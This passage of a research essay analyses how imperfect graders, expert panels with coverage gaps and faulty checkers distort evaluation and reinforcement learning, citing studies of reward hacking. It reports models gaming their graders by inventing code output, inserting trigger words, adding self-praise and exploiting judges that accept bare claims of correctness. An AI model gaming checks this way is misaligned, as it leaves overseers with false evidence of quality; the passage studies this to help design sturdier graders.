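The organizer can correct for a specialist who is rarely asked, but not for one who doesn't exist. Suppose the hospital hires a specialist for D but asks them about only 1% of the questions. The organizer can then count each of their vetoes as 100 errors. Out of 1,200 questions, the new specialist would see about 12 and veto D on about 9 of them, which implies 900 errors and gives the always-D system its true accuracy of 25%. This estimate would be very imprecise, with a standard error of about 25 points, compared with 4.5 if the organizer asked all four specialists equally often, but more questions would improve it. Without a specialist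 for D, the organizer has no vetoes to scale up, however many questions they add.

The method in *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* has the same limit. It allows the rate of complementary labels to differ between options, and it learns to recognize an option by comparing all the examples with those for which someone has ruled that option out. It also requires a known or estimated value for how often each option is the right answer. If nobody ever says "not D", the method has no examples showing what a question looks like when D is wrong.

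The organizer also has to estimate the transition matrix. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* argues that this is impossible without outside information, and uses 5 or 10 examples with known answers from each class. Mai and colleagues put the usual number at 2 to 5. Such examples are easy to get for pictures of animals, but in the hospital the organizer would need questions whose right answer is known to be D, and nobody on the panel can confirm that.

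False vetoes, by contrast, make a system look worse. With ten options and the 3.9% error rate of the crowdworkers in *CLImage*, Yin and colleagues' formula would put a system with 70% accuracy at about 46%, if the false vetoes were unrelated to the system's mistakes. A false veto of a right answer lowers the estimate this much because the formula counts it as nine errors. An organizer with both problems could get a plausible estimate because the false vetoes partly offset the effect of the gap.

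### Asking several specialists about the same question

The two-hospital argument assumes one veto per question and is only about totals. If the organizer asks all three specialists about the same question and all three say no, the answer must be D, the only option left.

A computer can sometimes do something similar with one veto per question. Lin and Lin (2022), in *Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates*, train a model to predict how likely each complementary label is for a given example, then choose the class whose row in the transition matrix is closest to the prediction. This works even if the matrix has no inverse, as long as the rows differ. Their error bound depends on the smallest distance between any two rows, which is 2/3 in the hospital, the same as for a complete panel of four.

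If questions about D resemble one another, a model could learn that their vetoes are spread evenly over A, B and C, and infer that the answer is D. But it would need many similar questions, and their content would have to determine the right answer. Lin and Lin leave cases where this fails to future work, though such cases may be common among questions that no single person can answer.

Other methods can still fail on the same data. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* reports that its method worked just as well with a matrix that had no inverse (98.7% accuracy on handwritten digits), but adds the condition that no column may be all zeros. The condition is probably needed because the method would otherwise fit the vetoes equally well by predicting D with certainty or by splitting its prediction evenly among A, B and C.

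In research on partial labels, where each example comes with a list of candidates that includes the right one, the "ambiguity degree" is the highest probability that any particular wrong option is also on the list. According to *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (2020), if this probability, γ, is below 1, each classification error has at least a 1 − γ chance of being detected. With a complete panel of four and one veto per question, γ is 2/3, so the chance is at least one third. Without a specialist for D, no one can veto option D, so it is always on the list, γ is 1 and the guarantee disappears.

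*Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) gives an example in which one wrong label always accompanies a particular right one and a correction still exists. *On the Power of Deep but Naive Partial Label Learning* (2020) therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that the right label is impossible to identify in such cases.

The hospital is another example if the organizer asks all three specialists every time. The remaining candidates are A and D, B and D, C and D, or D alone, and each list identifies a different right answer. But "A and D" identifies A only if the specialist for A would certainly have said no to a question about D. If that specialist might also stay silent because the case is unfamiliar, both A and D remain possible, and the always-D system again goes undetected.

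### How confirmations help

Yin and colleagues' protocol also records confirmations. On 300 of the 1,200 questions, a specialist confirmed A, B or C, so the always-D system was provably wrong on a quarter of all questions.

The organizer now has an estimate of 0% from the questions with a confirmation and 100% from those with a veto. With a complete panel, the two estimates should differ only by chance, because every question is equally likely to get a yes. Yin and colleagues' methods for combining the two kinds of label rely on both sets having the same mix of questions. Without a specialist for D, questions about D make up a third of the vetoed set and none of the confirmed set.

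How the organizer combines the labels makes a big difference:

| Method | Estimated accuracy of the always-D system |
|---|---|
| Vetoes only | 100% |
| Confirmations only | 0% |
| Average with equal weights | 50% |
| Maximum likelihood | 25% |

Inverse-variance weighting fails here because both sets of results have an observed variance of zero, so the formula for the weights divides zero by zero.

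Maximum likelihood gives the true value. Under Yin and colleagues' model, a system with accuracy A avoids a complementary label with probability (A + 2)/3 and gets a question with an ordinary label wrong with probability 1 − A. The system avoided a complementary label 900 times and got a question with an ordinary label wrong 300 times. These counts are most probable when 900/(A + 2) = 300/(1 − A), so A is 1/4.

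The method is sometimes less accurate when a specialist is missing, because its model still assumes a complete panel. For the better system described earlier, which answers D whenever it doesn't find the right answer, maximum likelihood estimates the accuracy at 78% when it is really 70%.

An organizer who knows that D has no specialist can estimate the accuracy better. Each specialist sees a third of the questions, so each confirmation stands for three questions. That system would match the specialist on 180 of the 300 confirmed questions, which implies 540 right answers among A, B and C. It would answer D on the other 120, which implies 360 wrong D answers. It answers D 660 times, so the other 300 D answers must be right. The total is 840 right answers out of 1,200, or 70%.

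This correction needs specialists who can reliably recognize the right answer when it belongs to their field, as a cardiologist often can for heart disease. On harder questions, specialists may only be able to rule options out. The organizer then has only the 900 vetoes, and the always-D system looks perfect. A missing specialist is therefore most dangerous when the remaining specialists can only rule options out.

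## How do filtering and training change the share of uncaught errors?

The simplest way to use a panel is as a filter: the organizer discards every answer that a specialist vetoes and keeps the rest. Suppose the model gives a right answer with probability r, makes an error that the panel can detect with probability d, and makes an escaping error with probability e. If the specialists catch every detectable error and never veto a right answer, only right answers and escaping errors pass. The chance that a passing answer is wrong is then

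e / (r + e)

On a question with r = 60%, d = 36% and e = 4%, the model is wrong 40% of the time, but a passing answer is wrong only 6.25% of the time. On a harder question, with r = 1%, d = 95% and e = 4%, a passing answer is wrong 80% of the time. Uncaught errors make up 4% of all answers in both cases, but on the harder question right answers make up only 1%. These percentages, like those in the other worked examples below, are illustrative.

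### Trying again until an answer passes

On the hard question, specialists veto 19 answers in 20, and an organizer who needs an answer will probably let the model try again. With up to 50 attempts, the chance that at least one answer passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The first answer to pass is wrong 80% of the time. The organizer therefore gets a wrong answer on about 74% of such questions, a right one on 18% and none on 8%. With a single attempt, the organizer would get an unvetoed wrong answer only 4% of the time.

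This kind of resampling often can't make weak models match strong ones, though some researchers in 2024 hoped it would. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed why in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks whose unit tests (automatic checks that run a program on sample inputs) miss some bugs. They filtered programs with the original tests, then used much larger test sets to judge which programs were correct. For several weaker models, the programs that passed the filter were correct less often than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap.

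The share of wrong programs among those that passed also rose with the number of attempts allowed, even though each attempt is independent of the ones before it. Stroebl and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of tasks. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so further attempts mostly add passing programs on the hard ones, where a program that passes is less likely to be correct.

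If half of all questions are like the easy one above and half are like the hard one, 12% of passing answers are wrong when each question gets one attempt, and 42% are wrong when the organizer allows up to 50. In the same mixture, an answer that passes only on the fifth attempt is wrong 65% of the time, compared with 12% for one that passes on the first. The number of attempts is therefore evidence about whether an answer is correct, and an organizer who keeps only the final answer loses that evidence.

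More attempts can do net harm even when computing is free. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the best limit for this mixture is two attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that, at the same ratio, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models they tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At high enough ratios, the best limit was zero.

Later work has made the limit exact. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of ending up with a right answer after at most N attempts as

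S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all. On the hard question a is 1% and s is 5%, so success can never exceed a/s, or 20%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise finds that the outcome depends on how well the model covers the good answers as well as on the checker's error rates. That is roughly the difference between the easy question and the hard one.

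Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-N-Reroll* that results with little computing generally cannot predict results with a lot of it. A trial that gives a panel three attempts per question may therefore not show how well the panel would do with 300.

The effect of improving models is less obvious. In the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, passing programs were wrong less often when they came from stronger models. But Iyengar finds that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

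These findings are compatible because they use different denominators. On the easy question above, 4 of every 40 wrong answers pass, or 10%. On the hard question, 4 of every 99 do, or 4%. Wrong answers are more likely to pass on the easy question, but an answer that passes there is far more likely to be right. A plausible explanation is that as a model improves, its detectable errors disappear faster than the ones that pass. The panel's output then becomes more accurate, while a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the panel can't detect.

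Developers also train models on filtered answers, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that wrong answers that pass the filter become mislabeled training examples. In the half-and-half mixture with 50 attempts, 42% of the examples would be wrong.

### When right answers and escaping errors earn the same reward

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so the 4% need not stay at 4%. In a standard version, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

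average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the policy, and β is the penalty weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers y. It is zero if the policy still behaves like the starting model and grows as the two diverge.

At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer, where R(y) is the answer's expected reward. Solving for π(y) shows that each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(R(y)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) gives the "Boltzmann optimizer", which has a formula of the same form, as one example of an optimizer. Its "optimizing power" corresponds to 1/β, so a smaller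 penalty weight β means a stronger optimizer.

The rescaling cancels when we compare right answers with escaping errors:

new ratio = old ratio × e^((R_right − R_escaping)/β)

If right answers and escaping errors both earn a reward of 1, the exponent is zero and their ratio doesn't change. On the easy question, the policy starts with 15 right answers for every escaping error and keeps that ratio however weak the penalty is. Only the share of detectable errors falls. With β = 0.5, the policy gives 87% right answers, 7% detectable errors and 6% escaping errors. As β approaches zero, it gives 93.75% right answers and 6.25% escaping errors, exactly the mix the filter would have let through.

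So training against a panel makes both uncaught errors and right answers more common by removing detectable errors. It does not by itself favor uncaught errors over right answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a consistent result from a setup without any penalty, where the share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow during training.

Theory gives a weaker guarantee when there is no penalty. Every mixture of passing answers then earns the full reward, so the result depends on the path training takes. For example, a very simple policy might store one adjustable score each for right answers, detectable errors and escaping errors. Plain gradient training raises the score of each passing kind in proportion to how often the policy already produces it, so the ratio of the more common kind to the rarer one grows. This would slowly drive escaping errors toward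 zero on the easy question and right answers toward zero on the hard question, where escaping errors outnumber right answers four to one. A neural network may not behave this way, but the example shows that training can change the ratio of right answers to escaping errors even when both earn the same reward.

### What false vetoes do

Specialists sometimes veto right answers, which can break the tie between a right answer and an uncaught error in the error's favor. A right answer to a complicated medical question makes claims about the heart, the kidneys and the patient's other drugs, and a specialist could mistakenly object to any of them. An error that lies entirely in a field nobody covers avoids this risk because no specialist reviews that field.

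Suppose specialists veto a random 10% of right answers and never veto an escaping error. A right answer then has an expected reward of 0.9, and an escaping error has a reward of 1.0. With a starting ratio of 15 right answers to 1 escaping error and a penalty weight of 0.02, the exponent is −0.1/0.02 = −5. The ratio falls by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, to roughly 1 to 10, so only about 9% of the policy's answers are right.

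A stronger penalty gives a very different result:

| Penalty weight β | Right | Detectable errors | Escaping errors | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 36% | 4% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 8% | 7% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 0% | 15% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 93% |
| 0.02 | 9% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

As the penalty gets weaker, accuracy first rises to about 90% and then falls sharply, while the share of answers that pass keeps rising. Accuracy rises at first because the difference in reward between right answers and detectable errors is large. It later falls because of the much smaller difference between right answers and errors that escape detection, which matters only under strong optimization. An organizer who sees only the last column would choose the worst policy in the table.

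When used only for filtering, the same false vetoes barely raise the share of wrong answers. If the organizer just discards vetoed answers from the starting model, 54 right answers and 4 escaping errors pass out of every 100, so 6.9% of the passing answers are wrong, compared with 6.25% without false vetoes. Filtering applies the right answers' 10% disadvantage once, while optimization compounds it.

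The organizer would not see the problem in the panel's average error rates either. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of training with imperfect graders, describe a common measure of a grader's quality: 1 minus the share of wrong answers it accepts minus the share of right answers it rejects. If the grader's errors are random, training should in theory move in the right direction as long as this number is positive. In the example it is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, well above zero. But the panel's errors aren't random. It accepts the same wrong answers every time, and the policy can produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first.

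More specialists mean more chances for a false veto. If each of ten specialists independently vetoes 2% of right answers, the panel rejects 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of right answers. The reward difference for an error outside all ten fields is then 0.18 instead of 0.1. With the same penalty weight of 0.02, fewer than 1% of the policy's answers would be right. But the specialists' false vetoes might always coincide, perhaps because they share a faulty set of test results. If these shared vetoes fall at random on 2% of right answers, the panel rejects only that 2%, and about 85% of the policy's answers stay right. The organizer therefore needs to know both how often each specialist makes false vetoes and how much those vetoes overlap.

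None of this work measures how often human specialists wrongly veto AI answers, but a 10% rate is not extreme for automated graders. In the studies Gupta and Joshi survey, rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, usually because of the format. Iyengar found that when an AI system had only one attempt at a software repair, filtering with an AI checker cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. This implies that the checker rejected nearly a quarter of the correct repairs.

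False vetoes may also be most common on hard problems, where they do the most damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which an AI checker without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If a panel rejects 49% of right answers to the hard question above, the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 80% to 89%, even without training.

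### Which false vetoes can a policy avoid?

The drop to 9% depends on specialists being equally likely to veto any right answer. If they instead never veto half of the right answers and veto the other half 20% of the time, the average false-veto rate is still 10%. But the never-vetoed right answers earn the same reward as escaping errors, and they outnumber those errors 7.5 to 1 at the start. Training preserves that ratio, so about 88% of the policy's answers are right even with a penalty weight of 0.02.

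A policy can therefore recover from false vetoes by giving different right answers. If the cardiologist objects to an unfamiliar drug name, the policy can use the familiar one. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a checker rejected correct answers in English and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. But rewording doesn't help if the cardiologist objects to the correct diagnosis itself. This seems most likely when the right answer is surprising, which is often when people most need a capable system's help.

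Cross and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a world with a finite number of states. A proxy is an imperfect stand-in for what people value, like the panel's reward here. If optimizing a proxy without limit is certain to lead to the worst outcome, the proxy must misrate every state that people consider perfect. Random false vetoes cause this misrating because they take full marks away from every right answer. If a few right answers keep full marks, they remain among the optimizer's best options.

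The type of uncaught error also matters. An error in a field without a specialist can avoid claims that anyone on the panel would check, and an omission removes claims from the answer, so both can lower the risk of a false veto. In the earlier example of two drugs that together damage the kidneys, the unsafe plan makes the same kinds of claims about the same drugs as a safe one. The cardiologist and the rheumatologist are about equally likely to veto either plan by mistake, so the tie remains.

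When an error consists of small departures that add up, the right answer may even be less likely than the wrong one to be vetoed by mistake. Five engineers who each see a 4% risk of failure, just under their 5% limit, are more likely to veto by mistake than five who each see a 1% risk. The false-veto argument is therefore strongest for omissions and missing fields, and weak or reversed for other errors.

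### Errors that are easier to produce or to reuse

Besides benefiting from false vetoes, uncaught errors may have an advantage because they are easier to produce than correct answers. For example, a model needs medical knowledge to write a correct follow-up plan, but not to leave it out. The formula for the best policy accounts for this difference in difficulty only through the starting ratio, and assumes that training eventually finds every answer that earns a reward. In practice, training can reinforce only the answers that the policy generates.

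If the policy writes eight answers at a time to the hard question, as in group-relative training, the chance that at least one is right is about 8%, and the chance that at least one is an escaping error is about 28%. In most groups where any answer passes, all the passing answers are wrong, so training reinforces only errors. These early updates make escaping errors even more common before the policy has had many chances to find a right answer.

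The same error may also go uncaught on more than one question. A model that habitually leaves out follow-up advice can get thousands of treatment plans past a panel if nobody on it checks for the omission, whereas the right drug for one patient is often wrong for the next. The formula treats each question separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. If a habit earns a slightly higher reward on many questions, training reinforces it on each one, and it can spread to questions outside the training set.

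This asymmetry is the least certain, because skills generalize as well as habits. A model that learns to check for drug interactions will give better answers to many patients, and training rewards it for that whenever the panel notices the improvement. Whether the habit or the skill spreads faster depends on the model and the questions.

### A theorem about what a proxy leaves out

The omission example resembles a theoretical result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but an AI system optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. A panel's verdict is such a proxy if it doesn't depend on something that makes an answer good, such as follow-up advice.

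The model assumes that the person's utility increases with every attribute and that the proxy increases with every attribute it includes. It also assumes that resources are limited, that increasing any attribute uses more of them, and that each attribute has a minimum value. Finally, it assumes that the proxy never changes and that the system optimizes it as much as possible.

Under these assumptions, if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

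The gains elsewhere might still make up for this, but a second theorem gives a condition under which they don't. The condition is that for every level of utility, however low, the set of states that are at least that good and possible with the available resources is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or worse than that level. When the condition holds, optimization pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

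One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but gives the system only two of these as its goal. Whichever two the designer chooses, total utility eventually falls below its starting level. If the two are revenue and engagement quality, utility rises first.

A panel that only issues vetoes does not meet the second part of the first assumption. Once the cardiac part of a plan is good enough to pass, improving it further does not raise the reward, so there is no reason to make the follow-up advice worse for its sake. This is the equal-reward case again. But if cardiologists sometimes veto by mistake, and do so less often when the cardiac part is longer and more carefully argued, then every improvement raises the expected reward a little. Uncertain vetoes bring the panel closer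 to meeting the theorem's conditions.

The assumption about resources holds only in some settings. If answers have a length limit, a longer defense of the cardiac treatment leaves less room for follow-up advice. Without a limit, a model could improve both, and training may even cause this by accident if the same careful reasoning produces better advice on each. The theorem assumes that such joint improvements eventually stop, but nobody has shown how soon that happens for written answers.

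Real training also stops short of the extreme state that the theorem describes, because a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the starting model, as in the rows of the table with a β of 0.2 or more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can gain from an incomplete proxy if the system leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. But the usual penalty discourages every change in behavior equally, not just the changes that nobody checks.

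In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) raises two objections to the compactness condition, and both apply to panels. The first is that the predicted harm depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall. In Neth's example, utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, neither can go below zero, and the system maximizes happiness alone. Total utility ends at about 4.25, which is a loss if the world started with 3 units of each but a gain if it started with 2 of each. A panel with a coverage gap may similarly improve a poor model and make a good one worse.

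The second objection is that the condition excludes any utility measure with a lower bound. For example, a score that counts answers as right or wrong cannot go below zero, so the second theorem doesn't apply to it. The first theorem doesn't depend on this condition, but it doesn't establish whether the result is good or bad.

Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that any possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimization eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. An organizer can judge whether such a condition holds. It holds for follow-up advice if the starting model usually gives some, and if a plan with none would be worse than today's plans however good the rest of it was. It would fail for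 an attribute that hardly matters, such as the order in which the plan lists the drugs.

Adding a specialist for every omitted attribute would not remove the problem completely. Cross and colleagues study proxies that include everything people care about but weigh it differently. They imagine a restaurant run by an AI system that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights, the system may give up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible. Such a harmful proxy exists whenever people would dislike at least one of the efficient compromises, meaning those in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Cross and colleagues prove only that these proxies exist, and do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. The equivalent for a panel is a group of specialists who together cover every field, with nobody responsible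 for deciding how much one field should give up for another.

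## Do models in training find the mistakes their graders accept?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the answers it writes, so an error that every grader would accept may never spread because the model never makes it. Several research groups tested this in 2026, most of them by planting a known fault in a grader and tracking what a model learned from it. The grader was nearly always a single program, set of tests or AI judge, so applying the results to a panel of specialists takes some inference.

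### Random errors and errors that a model can trigger

A grader's error is random if it doesn't depend on what the answer contains, as when a checker accepts one in five wrong answers, chosen at random. It is systematic if it depends on some feature of the question or the answer. A model can learn to produce or avoid such a feature.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums of three to six decimal numbers, for which an exact checker is easy to write. During 500 training steps, a faulty copy of the checker assigned the rewards while the exact one measured the model's true accuracy. The table shows how two models scored on 500 new sums after training. Before training, they scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

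| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
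| Accepts anything that contains a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo3-7B still ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers. The damage was far greater when models could get wrong answers accepted at will. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass the checker that accepted approximate answers. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from and its accuracy stalled.

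The polite word also caused a plateau, because the models put it in front of working that was mostly sound. With the programming word, the models instead wrote something that looked like code and invented its output without doing the calculation, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, the average score of all answers that contain a trigger, where the exact checker scores each answer relative to its group. It is positive when the trigger tends to accompany right answers. They trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-token phrase as its trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear during training and do no harm. Two phrases had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's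 answers and the second in 5.9%. The models trained with them ended at 2% and 89% accuracy, respectively. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, sometimes even when they were rare, because learning to do the sums also made the model use them more often.

Some errors planted in the checker had almost no effect. Another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the programming word, so it learned as if the checker had no error. When the checker accepted wrong answers of a certain length, most models couldn't reliably write answers of that length, and in most settings fewer than 30% of wrong answers passed.

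The programming word also did little damage if it worked only half the time, perhaps because honest attempts soon earned more reward than the word did. Escaping errors and in-field misses differ in a similar way. An escaping error passes every time, while an error that a specialist can detect passes only when the specialist slips. If the result generalizes, a coverage gap is more dangerous to train against than an equally common error that a specialist overlooks half the time.

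A checker's average error rate did not reliably predict how well models trained with it would do. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximations a checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value, so it accepted strictly fewer kinds of wrong answer. The models still did worse than with the full range, especially OLMo3-7B, probably because the reward now consistently favored overestimates or underestimates.

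They also tried alternating the faulty checker with the exact one. Where the faulty checker alone caused a plateau, an exact check at every tenth step reduced the plateau to a delay. With the programming word, checking that often only slowed the model's collapse, and preventing it took an exact check at every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working, so the faulty checker passed everything and all the useful learning came from the exact one. Panels exist because nobody has an exact checker, but an occasional, expensive review of the whole answer might serve the same purpose.

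Another experiment comes close to testing the earlier argument that false vetoes can push a model toward errors that always pass. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted the polite word and made it also reject correct answers written in English. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, which happened to stop it from using the polite word, and it learned the task late but well. OLMo3-7B, which had merely plateaued when the polite word was the checker's only flaw, collapsed completely. The experiment supports the argument only loosely, because the rejections followed a rule rather than being random.

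The rest of the study is reasonably robust. The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse was the same with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter model. But all the results come from one kind of arithmetic and from faults the researchers invented.

### The case for imperfect graders

Random errors do less damage because they tend to cancel. Suppose that with probability p the grader reverses its verdict on every answer in a group. Group-relative training scores each answer against the group's average, so a full reversal turns an answer's score A into −A. On average the answer receives

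(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 20%, the push is 60% as strong as it should be but still points the right way, and at p = 50% it disappears.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) present this derivation in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and tested it by training an 8-billion-parameter model on the short MBPP programming tasks. Without grading errors, the model scored 89.0% late in training. With whole-group reversals at rates of up to 20%, it scored within one percentage point of that, and at 30% it scored two points lower. The uncertainty intervals are wider than these differences, and at 20% the interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. In a small trial on graduate-level science questions, the best scores were also similar, at 60.0% without errors and 60.3% with 30% reversals.

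Errors that affect individual answers within a group seem to lower the model's score more than whole-group reversals do. At a 10% error rate, the model's best score was 86.4% with individual errors and 89.1% with whole-group reversals, compared with 90.0% without errors, but the 86.4% figure is based on only two runs.

This is reassuring for a panel whose specialists occasionally err in either direction, but that reassurance doesn't extend to coverage gaps. Plesner and colleagues redraw the errors each time a question comes up, and they note that this does not model a grader's persistent blind spots.

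Their own runs with AI judges in place of tests hint at the difference. A model trained against a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model peaked at 70.4% after 39 steps and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the tests that a program actually passed, so a low rate of false vetoes did not prevent the decline. Because there was only one run per judge, and each judge graded a different model's answers, it is unclear exactly what went wrong.

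### Which accepted error spreads first?

AI judges that compare a mathematics answer with a reference solution sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a stray symbol, random characters or a bare claim to be correct. A judge may have many such flaws, and a developer can't tell from a list of them which one a model will find.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple predictor called exposure. It is the share of the starting policy's answers that show a faulty pattern, multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. With 256 answers per training step, the pattern is rewarded an average of 256 times its exposure at each step. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about 6 times per step, while one that appears in 0.3% and passes 95% of the time is rewarded less than once on average.

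Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 known patterns and seven judges, with a policy of 1.5 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled answers contained one of the patterns, so they first fine-tuned it on examples in which they had replaced about a quarter of the answers with faulty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting models so that a pattern's frequency was unrelated to how readily the judges accepted it.

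In 12 of the 36 main runs, a pattern took off, meaning that its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next test. The first pattern to take off had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

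Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a pattern takes off at all. Given one pattern that took off and one that didn't, exposure ranks them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate alone.

Six later runs are a cleaner test. In each, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure favored one pattern while frequency or the false-positive rate favored the other. They recorded their predictions before training, and exposure predicted the result correctly in all six runs.

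The patterns that took off in the main runs had collected between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand, and none took off with an expected rate below 1.92 rewards per step. In the three control runs without seeding, no pattern took off within 300 steps, but that was too short to show whether one eventually would. At the policy's natural frequencies, a pattern's expected rate was below 0.03 rewards per step, even if the judge accepted everything. At 0.03 per step, collecting 234 rewards would take about 7,800 steps. The pattern might die out before then, or it might speed up as rewards reinforce it.

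All the takeoffs happened on hard questions, which the starting policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Group-relative training explains why, because it gives a passing answer a higher score when fewer of the other attempts pass. If the faulty answer is the only one of eight to pass, it scores about 2.5. If six of the eight pass, each scores only about 0.5. On easy questions, patterns with an expected rate as high as 9.4 rewards per step stayed flat. The hard and easy questions came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. The result is still worrying for anyone who relies on a panel, since hard questions are the reason for having one.

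Exposure predicts which pattern spreads first, but not necessarily which one dominates at the end. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the other pattern later replaced the one that had spread first, and in each case the judge accepted the replacement more often. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the average reward rises to that pattern's acceptance rate, and only answers that the judge accepts even more often can still become more common. Long training would therefore tend to favor errors that pass every time, as escaping errors do, as long as the policy still writes them occasionally.

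Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule. Blocking the pattern that had previously taken over delayed the first takeoff by only 10 and 20 steps, after which a different pattern took over. A judge's overall accuracy also offered little protection. On hard questions, a pattern took off with all three starting models under the judge that graded ordinary answers more accurately (97.9%), but with only one under a closely related judge (93.3%).

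The seeding in this study is an obvious worry. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided it by building biases into the judging instead of seeding the model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general instructions and on health questions. One AI judge scored each answer against written criteria, and a second added a bonus whenever it detected a particular feature, which could be certain words, a tone of blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and bias, the model began to exploit the bias after 68 to 478 training steps. In the other two it never did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded features were too rare in those two cases, which would fit the results on exposure, but they didn't test this.

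How quickly the model exploited a feature depended on how that feature related to real success early in training. Features that appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones spread within roughly 120 steps. Self-praise was more common in worse answers, and the model took 460 and 478 steps to exploit it. This resembles the finding that training spreads phrases with a positive conditional advantage along with the skill they accompany.

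Self-praise, the bias the model was slowest to exploit, did the most harm on both a health benchmark and the general instructions. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training without a bias. It scored 44.4% and 43.2% after exploiting the two faster biases, but only 36.1% after exploiting self-praise. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a short trial would have missed the two worst outcomes.

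### Errors that came with the tests

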